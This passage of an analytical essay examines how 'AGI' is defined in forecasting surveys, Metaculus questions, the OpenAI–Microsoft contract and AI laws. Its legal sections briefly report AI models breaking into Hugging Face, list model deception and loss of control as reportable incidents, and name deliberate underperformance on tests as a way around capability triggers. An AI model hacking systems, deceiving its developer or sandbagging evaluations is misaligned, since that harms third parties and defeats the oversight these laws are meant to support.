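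The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about three years later. In October 2025, Grace wrote in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods that results from a 2024 survey were "coming soon". It would be useful to know whether the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has persisted after such rapid progress.

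### Sceptics and worriers, one definition

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were "concerned", all of them specialists in relevant fields. The other half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting things like elections and wars. The institute paid them to read, discuss and try to understand one another's arguments.

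Both groups forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe, which the institute had defined beforehand as either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the two groups hardly changed their forecasts.

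| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

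The groups nearly agreed on whether something close to AGI would arrive this century, so their dispute about risk was over what would happen afterwards. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The last two rows suggest that much of the disagreement was about speed, because both groups saw serious harm as a real possibility over a thousand years. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

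Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point, so the next few years may not resolve the argument. The study shows that a large disagreement can remain even when people share a careful definition. But it can't show how much of the disagreement among AI researchers in general is substantive, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their disagreement.

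The institute has since set up a larger panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. The date of 2050 comes from the April and May 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as an AI system that people can buy and that meets two conditions.

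- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile of professionals in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour it would replace.

The headline date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

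The institute first reported that experts in an earlier survey gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds cures for cancer by itself. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world resembled this scenario. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will say so should give a majority no chance of saying so. After *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed this out, the institute reworded its result, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The critic also noted that different wording in one of the institute's earlier surveys had changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

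### Who is predicting what in late 2026

Many forecasters shortened their dates in the autumn of 2026, but they often had different milestones in mind.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do | More than 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
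| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Legg's forecast comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and Hassabis's from The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Hassabis seems slightly less optimistic than Legg, but his standard for AGI is higher. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could have done that. If Legg thinks Minimal AGI will arrive a year or two before a system that could pass Hassabis's test, the two may not disagree at all.

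Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, forecast other milestones instead of "AGI". They say a Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather use only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, a much higher standard than Legg's. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. These forecasts are compatible with Legg's, because the same person can give Minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance.

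The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a date more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, and their different definitions can't explain the gap. The panel forecasts when AI will beat the 90th percentile of professionals on 90% of their tasks. That should be easier than beating the top experts at virtually everything, which is the AI Futures Project's threshold, so other things being equal, the panel's date should be earlier.

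A few smaller differences could instead explain part of the gap. The panel's definition includes a cost limit, and a majority has to agree that a system meets the definition, which might take a while. The panel also answered in the spring, before Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic. But in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo already expected an "Automated Coder", an earlier milestone, by mid-2028. It is hard to believe that these differences account for two decades, so the dispute between the AI Futures Project and the median panelist seems to be mostly substantive.

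Recent scores don't clearly show which side is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups had predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well. So two people can expect the same test results and disagree about what those results will lead to.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period of 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd expected models to score 32%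 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

These results are a reason to trust the panel's 2050 date less, but not a reason to replace it with 2028. A forecaster can underestimate benchmarks and revenue and still be right that the last few abilities will take a long time. Todd could score these forecasts only because they were about revenue and test results. If they had been about "AGI by 2026", he would first have had to argue about what "AGI" means.

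Newer terms can also have more than one meaning. Todd describes an Automated Coder as AI that can replace a company's whole software engineering staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it exists when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose that in a month AI alone would finish 60 pieces of work, the engineers alone 50, and both together 200. A company forced to choose would keep the AI, so it would have an Automated Coder by the second definition. It wouldn't have one by the first, because firing the engineers would reduce its monthly output from 200 pieces of work to 60.

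A company is unlikely to fire its engineers to find out, but it could have AI work alone for a month on one set of projects and engineers work without AI on a similar set, then compare the results. That would be a better test than METR's time horizons, which the project originally used to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

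### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On the forecasting website Metaculus, thousands of people predict when events will happen, and the site judges their answers by written rules. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has two main AGI questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one about the first "general" AI system. Each requires a single system to do four things.

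| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of students on the SAT's mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
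| Games or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

These rules are far clearer than "human-level", and somebody who has never thought about intelligence could check most of them. But a company could meet every rule for "general" AI without causing the change that most people want to predict. A system could talk convincingly for two hours, do well in exams, solve short programming problems and build the car, yet lose track of any project that lasts a week and cost more per hour than a team of lawyers. Employers would have little use for such a system, but Metaculus would have to announce that general AI had arrived, because the rules set no limit on cost and the system has to pass the Turing test only once.

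The change could also come without any AI meeting a forecasting question's rules. An AI that had taken over all of a company's research might be unable to assemble a model car. A system might have the ability that the question about "weakly general" AI was meant to detect but fail on a technicality, because the Loebner contest has lapsed and nobody can easily confirm that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT papers.

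Sarma and colleagues think that rules like these make dates on forecasting sites too early, because the sites have to replace a broad idea with a narrower and easier target. That seems right about the exams and the programming problems, but the model car could have the opposite effect if robots improve more slowly than software. So Metaculus's definition could make its date earlier or later than a survey's, depending on which rule a system meets last.

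### What a forecasting question needs

A definition of "AGI" made for forecasting can, in Carnap's terms, give up some similarity to ordinary usage in exchange for exactness and fruitfulness. But it needs four things.

- **A resolvable test.** Somebody has to be able to carry it out by the deadline, and people with opposite views about AI should agree on the result. The institute's definition of existential catastrophe is exact, but no one can wait a million years to check it.
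- **A fixed comparison group.** Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. A commenter on Todd's essay makes the same point about tools: a mathematician with a computer algebra program can do far more than one with a pencil. If the comparison is with whatever professionals can do at the time, every improvement in AI tools raises the standard that AI has to meet.
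- **Limits on cost and reliability.** A system that does a job correctly half the time, or at a hundred times the normal price, may be scientifically important without being much use to an employer.
- **A link to consequences.** A "yes" should tell people to expect something, or to do something, that a "no" would not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition does fairly well. It fixes the comparison at 2025 performance and limits the cost to five times a worker's wage, although a company would rarely pay that much for similar work. Its weakest point is the test, a majority vote of panelists, which can depend on what they think "AGI" ought to mean as well as on what the system can do. The two wordings in Grace and colleagues' survey are clearly linked to consequences, but nobody could check "every task", and neither wording says how reliable the machines must be.

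Suppose someone asks, "Will we have AGI by 2030?" and mainly wants to know whether AI will be able to do office jobs. A better question might be the following.

> Before 1 January 2031, will an independent testing organisation report that one AI system on sale to the public has passed this test? The organisation chooses the 20 computer-based occupations that employed the most Americans in 2025, and collects 20 real projects from each, all of which took a professional between one day and four weeks. It keeps the projects secret until the test. The system receives the same instructions, files and software as the professional did. A person may answer its questions as a client would, but may not do any of the work. Experienced clients, who don't know who did the work, compare it with that of professionals who had at least five years' experience and worked without AI in 2025. The system passes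 if the clients rate its work as at least as good on 90% of all the projects and on 80% of those in each occupation, and if it costs no more than the professional did and makes serious mistakes no more often. If no organisation runs the test in time, the question is void.

Under this definition, the disagreement is about particular projects rather than intelligence. Developers can't easily train a system on the projects because they haven't seen them. Because the test limits cost and mistakes, an employer would have a reason to buy a system that passed. Voiding the question if nobody runs the test keeps a lack of money for testing from counting as evidence that AI is weak.

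The test's numbers are partly arbitrary, it would be expensive, and a system near the threshold could pass or fail by luck. Clients might recognise an AI's style even if nobody told them who did the work. The test would also provide little evidence about whether AI could discover general relativity, so it would be a poor question for Hassabis. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would do better to ask about AI research, perhaps using the comparison between AI and engineers working separately.

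A companion question could cover the consequences: if a system passes, will the number of Americans working in those 20 occupations fall by at least a fifth within three years? Narayanan and Kapoor could then answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while the AI Futures Project could answer yes to both. METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used similar conditional questions. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI's ability to do AI research advanced in particular ways.

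### "Transformative AI"

Some forecasters avoid these difficulties by defining AI by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that people often make this more precise by requiring a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, the world economy would double in less than three years.

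The term is defined directly by the AI's consequences. It doesn't need separate limits on cost and reliability, since a system too expensive or unreliable to use would not have those consequences. Todd likes that it leaves open whether the AI has to be general. A system that was very good at scientific research and bad at everything else could qualify.

This definition works poorly as a resolvable test because people may recognise the change only long afterwards, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to defining AGI by its economic effects. The growth version is easier to check, but still only once the change is under way. Todd adds that the definition doesn't indicate which systems would be transformative, so it doesn't help anyone recognise one in advance. The comparison with past revolutions is also vague unless people agree on what to measure, such as growth, population or working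 life.

A date for transformative AI also depends on both when the technology is developed and how quickly people adopt it, so people who agree about the technology can still give very different dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The institute's panel shows that forecasts of AI's effects can diverge widely from forecasts of its abilities. In the spring 2026 survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. The median expert's answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that it exists. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a mean and the other comes from medians. But some experts may well expect AI to transform the world before it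 meets the panel's definition of AGI. If they are right, a government that waited for AGI before preparing would be too late.

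## Definitions for contracts and law

The stakes of defining AGI badly are higher in a contract than in a forecast, because a company may lose its rights to a technology rather than a bet. OpenAI and Microsoft ran this risk for nearly seven years, because Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### The AGI clause

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest in it and become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts from that announcement and traces the clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), only OpenAI's board could declare that it had achieved AGI. After such a declaration, Microsoft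 could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones.

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

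This definition is a strange account of general intelligence, because a system that only chose advertisements could qualify if it was profitable enough, while competition could keep a system as versatile as a person from qualifying by driving down its price. But the definition made commercial sense, since Microsoft's rights would last until investors could collect the returns OpenAI had promised them.

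The profit test was also less exact than it sounds, because it depended on whether the systems *could* generate the profits, which somebody had to estimate. The reports also differ on how the test related to the board's power to declare AGI. In The Information's account, AGI could not count as achieved until OpenAI's systems passed the profit test, which would have protected Microsoft from an early declaration. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration, which would not have given Microsoft that protection.

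In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also attached fewer consequences to the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. They replaced the terms again two months later.

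| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Is Microsoft's licence exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause is no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because it isn't clear from the published terms why the companies changed them or whether the panel still has a role. In September, Brockman said that "AGI" no longer had its contractual role, which supports Willison's reading.

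Suppose the October 2025 terms had still applied when OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI had declared that Astra was AGI. Half the panel votes yes, using the charter's definition, and half votes no, using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They all agree about what Astra can do, so their dispute is verbal, and the subscript test would show this within minutes. But it would not be *merely* verbal, because the contract has only one "AGI" in it and the panel must give a single answer about whether the payments have stopped. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, every year of disagreement would be worth $5 billion to one of the companies.

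Unlike a philosopher or a psychologist, the panel would have to work out what the two companies had agreed to, even if another definition was better for science. If the companies had agreed on the profit test, part of the dispute would be substantive, because the experts could disagree about what Astra was able to earn.

Fixed dates avoid disputes over definitions because it is clear when a date has passed, but they stay the same whatever is built in the meantime. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that could do most of the world's work, Microsoft would keep its licence for another four years, which the original clause was written to prevent.

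### Laws that avoid the word

The main AI laws in force don't mention AGI. They apply to "frontier" models or models that pose "systemic risk", defined mostly by the computing power used to train them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes "frontier model" as a label with a shifting meaning that lawmakers have tied to compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic.

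| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | When developers must report incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test | Without undue delay | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
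| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for developers. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in January. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

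The EU comes closest to defining general intelligence. Its AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is much like AGI-breadth. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

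California's law also depends on what counts as an incident. Developers must report four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
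- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law didn't cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's definition of an incident was precise, but it left out an event that both Wiener and OpenAI thought it should cover.

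#### Two federal texts that use the words

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, an AI system must be able to pursue broad objectives autonomously for long periods and to match or exceed human performance in most domains, and it must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet these conditions also qualifies. The bill hasn't become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

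The word "match" makes the bill's definition of superintelligence a low standard. Good and Bostrom would not call a machine superintelligent if it only equalled people, however autonomous it was. A senator using the bill's definition could therefore have a purely verbal dispute with Bostrom about whether superintelligence existed.

That would matter little under the bill as drafted, because a developer's duties don't depend on the definition. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit it for evaluation before deploying it, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill uses "superintelligence" mainly to specify what the Department of Energy should watch for and plan against.

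The defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, uses "artificial general intelligence" in a similar way. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026 and made AGI one of the committee's subjects. A vague term does little harm there, since a committee can study several kinds of AGI at once, but it would do more harm in a law that fined companies for building AGI.

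### Four kinds of trigger

Lawmakers can avoid relying on the word "AGI" by making a duty depend on computing power, measured ability, effects in the world, or a decision by an official body.

| Trigger | Is it clear? | How could a company evade it? | When does it apply? | What sets it off by mistake? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes; engineers can count operations | Use more efficient methods, or train on a larger model's answers | Before or during training | Large, harmless models | Small, dangerous ones |
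| Measured capability | Only as clear as the test | Train for the test, or make the model underperform | Once somebody runs the test | Models that are good only at tests | Abilities nobody tested |
| Effect in the world | Yes for revenue and injuries, less so for "loss of control" | Conceal the incident, or divide the business | After the effect | Very little | The first disaster |
| Declaration by a body | Not until the body decides | Lobby its members, or withhold evidence | Whenever the body acts | Excessive caution | Whatever the body overlooks |

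Compute is a popular legal threshold because a company knows before training whether the law will apply. But compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. California's and New York's laws apply only above 10²⁶, so some of the most capable models may not legally be "frontier models" in either state. A commenter cautions that the disclosure covers most of this year's Claude models, not all, and that the largest may well exceed the threshold.

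The most prominent proposal for a capability trigger comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is a much better basis than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan noted. A company near a limit could therefore keep its pretrained model unchanged, put all its effort into reinforcement learning, and release a much more capable system without crossing the limit.

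How sensitive a trigger should be depends on what it makes people do. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the trigger would prevent the harm, it is worth setting off when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose failing to catch a dangerous model would cost $2 billion. A trigger that only requires $2 million worth of testing is worth setting off when there is a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. A trigger that blocks the model for six months, at a cost of $1 billion, is worth setting off only when that chance is at least one in three. One threshold can't suit both, so it makes more sense to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and to require evidence of dangerous ability before blocking any of them.

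Combining triggers can also spare developers who pose little risk. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also pass a financial test, such as $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder. A university with one large model would be exempt. But requiring both conditions can also exempt risky developers that meet only one.

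### A cheap model below the line

Imagine a start-up with annual revenue of $3 million. It trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, many of them answers from a larger company's model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{24}$$

With rented chips this would cost about $2.5 million. The start-up then trains the model a little further on biology papers. The result is mediocre at most things but can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

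The model used 18% of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than 2% of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk if someone alerted the Commission to it. California's SB 53 would not apply. The start-up would not have to report an incident under that law even if the model helped to kill people, because the law covers only incidents that involve frontier models.

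The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. The start-up's $2.5 million was below that threshold, so that version would not have covered it either.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁴ operations would cover this model, but it would also cover many harmless ones and wouldn't work for long. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.8 × 10²⁴ in less than four years.

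A capability trigger is better suited to this case. A law could require anyone releasing a model, whatever its size, to first run a short standard test of its dangerous biological knowledge. Missing a dangerous model could lead to thousands of deaths, while a false alarm would do little harm. Some developers would still skip the test or cheat, so society also needs defences that don't depend on identifying the model. Anthropic's framework, for example, includes investment in resisting biological attacks and cyberattacks.

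A law that applied only to AGI would do no better than one based on compute, because the start-up's model falls far short of a well-educated adult in most respects. Its danger comes from a single ability.

### Whether policy needs a named milestone

Laws can do without "AGI" and "superintelligence", but the words may still be useful in politics, partly because they attract attention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps like his proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. The accord probably made more headlines under that name than it would have under one about evaluator access.

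A second reason is coordination. Governments that expect the same event can prepare for it together, even if each would describe it slightly differently. A treaty also needs a line that every party can recognise when another party crosses it. Computing power has been the most popular choice, because inspectors can find large data centres. backslashN worries that this will fail if developers can build frontier models with much less computing power than inspectors watch for. A line based on what a system can do would then be more valuable, though harder to check.

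The main objection is that people may wait for the milestone before acting. If a government's emergency plan starts when AGI arrives, every argument about whether it has arrived delays the plan. The argument over Astra has gone on for three months. The start-up's dangerous model, or an AI that had taken over one company's research, could do harm while officials were still arguing about what "AGI" means.

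Whoever defines the milestone also gains power over everyone who relies on it. When the AGI clause stopped suiting OpenAI and Microsoft, they rewrote it. Aguilera Briones points out that a country relying on someone else's definition doesn't have a comparable say in revising it. Shared definitions still let countries recognise one another's audits and spare small states the work of writing their own, and Aguilera Briones doesn't object to them as long as each country can refuse revisions.

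The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how a treaty could get some of the benefits of both a general definition and a specific list. It bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose, so it covers newly invented poisons without amendment. It also lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A treaty on AI could state its aim with a word such as "superintelligence" and attach a list of measurable triggers that the parties revise every year. Disputes about the word would then matter less, because inspections would depend on the list.

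### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law to stop AI from improving itself without human control. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei describes "recursive self-improvement" as a spectrum, though people treat it as something that is either happening or not. At one end, a model writes code to filter data, and at the other, models build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. His proposal would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and it does not define where on the spectrum the danger begins.

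This makes it unnecessary to define AGI or recursive self-improvement, but it creates three other questions of definition.

Suppose a law imposes a waiting period on any model that is at least 20% better than the company's previous one. A company could release ten models, each 5% better than the last, and end up with one 63% better without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close this loophole.

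Whether one model's capabilities are "significantly greater" than another's can depend on the measure. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different scores on a capability index. If the law measured capabilities by loss, OpenAI could have used o3 to help develop its successor immediately. If it used the index, OpenAI would have had to wait two months. Two people who agreed about everything o3 could do might therefore disagree about whether the law required the delay.

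**Which uses count as improving future models?** Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, which covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work can continue during the wait. But suppose an engineer uses the new model to fix a training program for a safety project, and the same fix makes the next model's training 10% faster. The engineer has then helped make a more capable model through work aimed at safety.

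Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count that as capabilities work, because they include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't advance capabilities much through work that falls outside it. They propose that companies log what they use their chips for and publish the totals, and that outside auditors check them. They estimate that, with enough precautions, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

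Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for such a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the definition should still work when companies relabel what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but restricting all of it would prevent the company from doing safety research or serving customers. So they accept some complexity in the definition and prefer to err toward counting harmless work as capabilities work in unclear cases.

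The same preference makes sense for "significantly greater". A false alarm would keep a company from using one model for one purpose for two or three months, but the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research. That is a small enough burden to justify a broad rule, such as requiring a wait if the model shows a large improvement on *any* of several measures. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait, and that agency could also update the list of measures.

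Better definitions would not answer the critics who think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström calculates that even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, six generations of models would take only 84 days longer. Amodei calls Anthropic's wait a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such models altogether, even if its competitors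 don't. He and Amodei could still disagree about that even if they defined every word in the proposal the same way.
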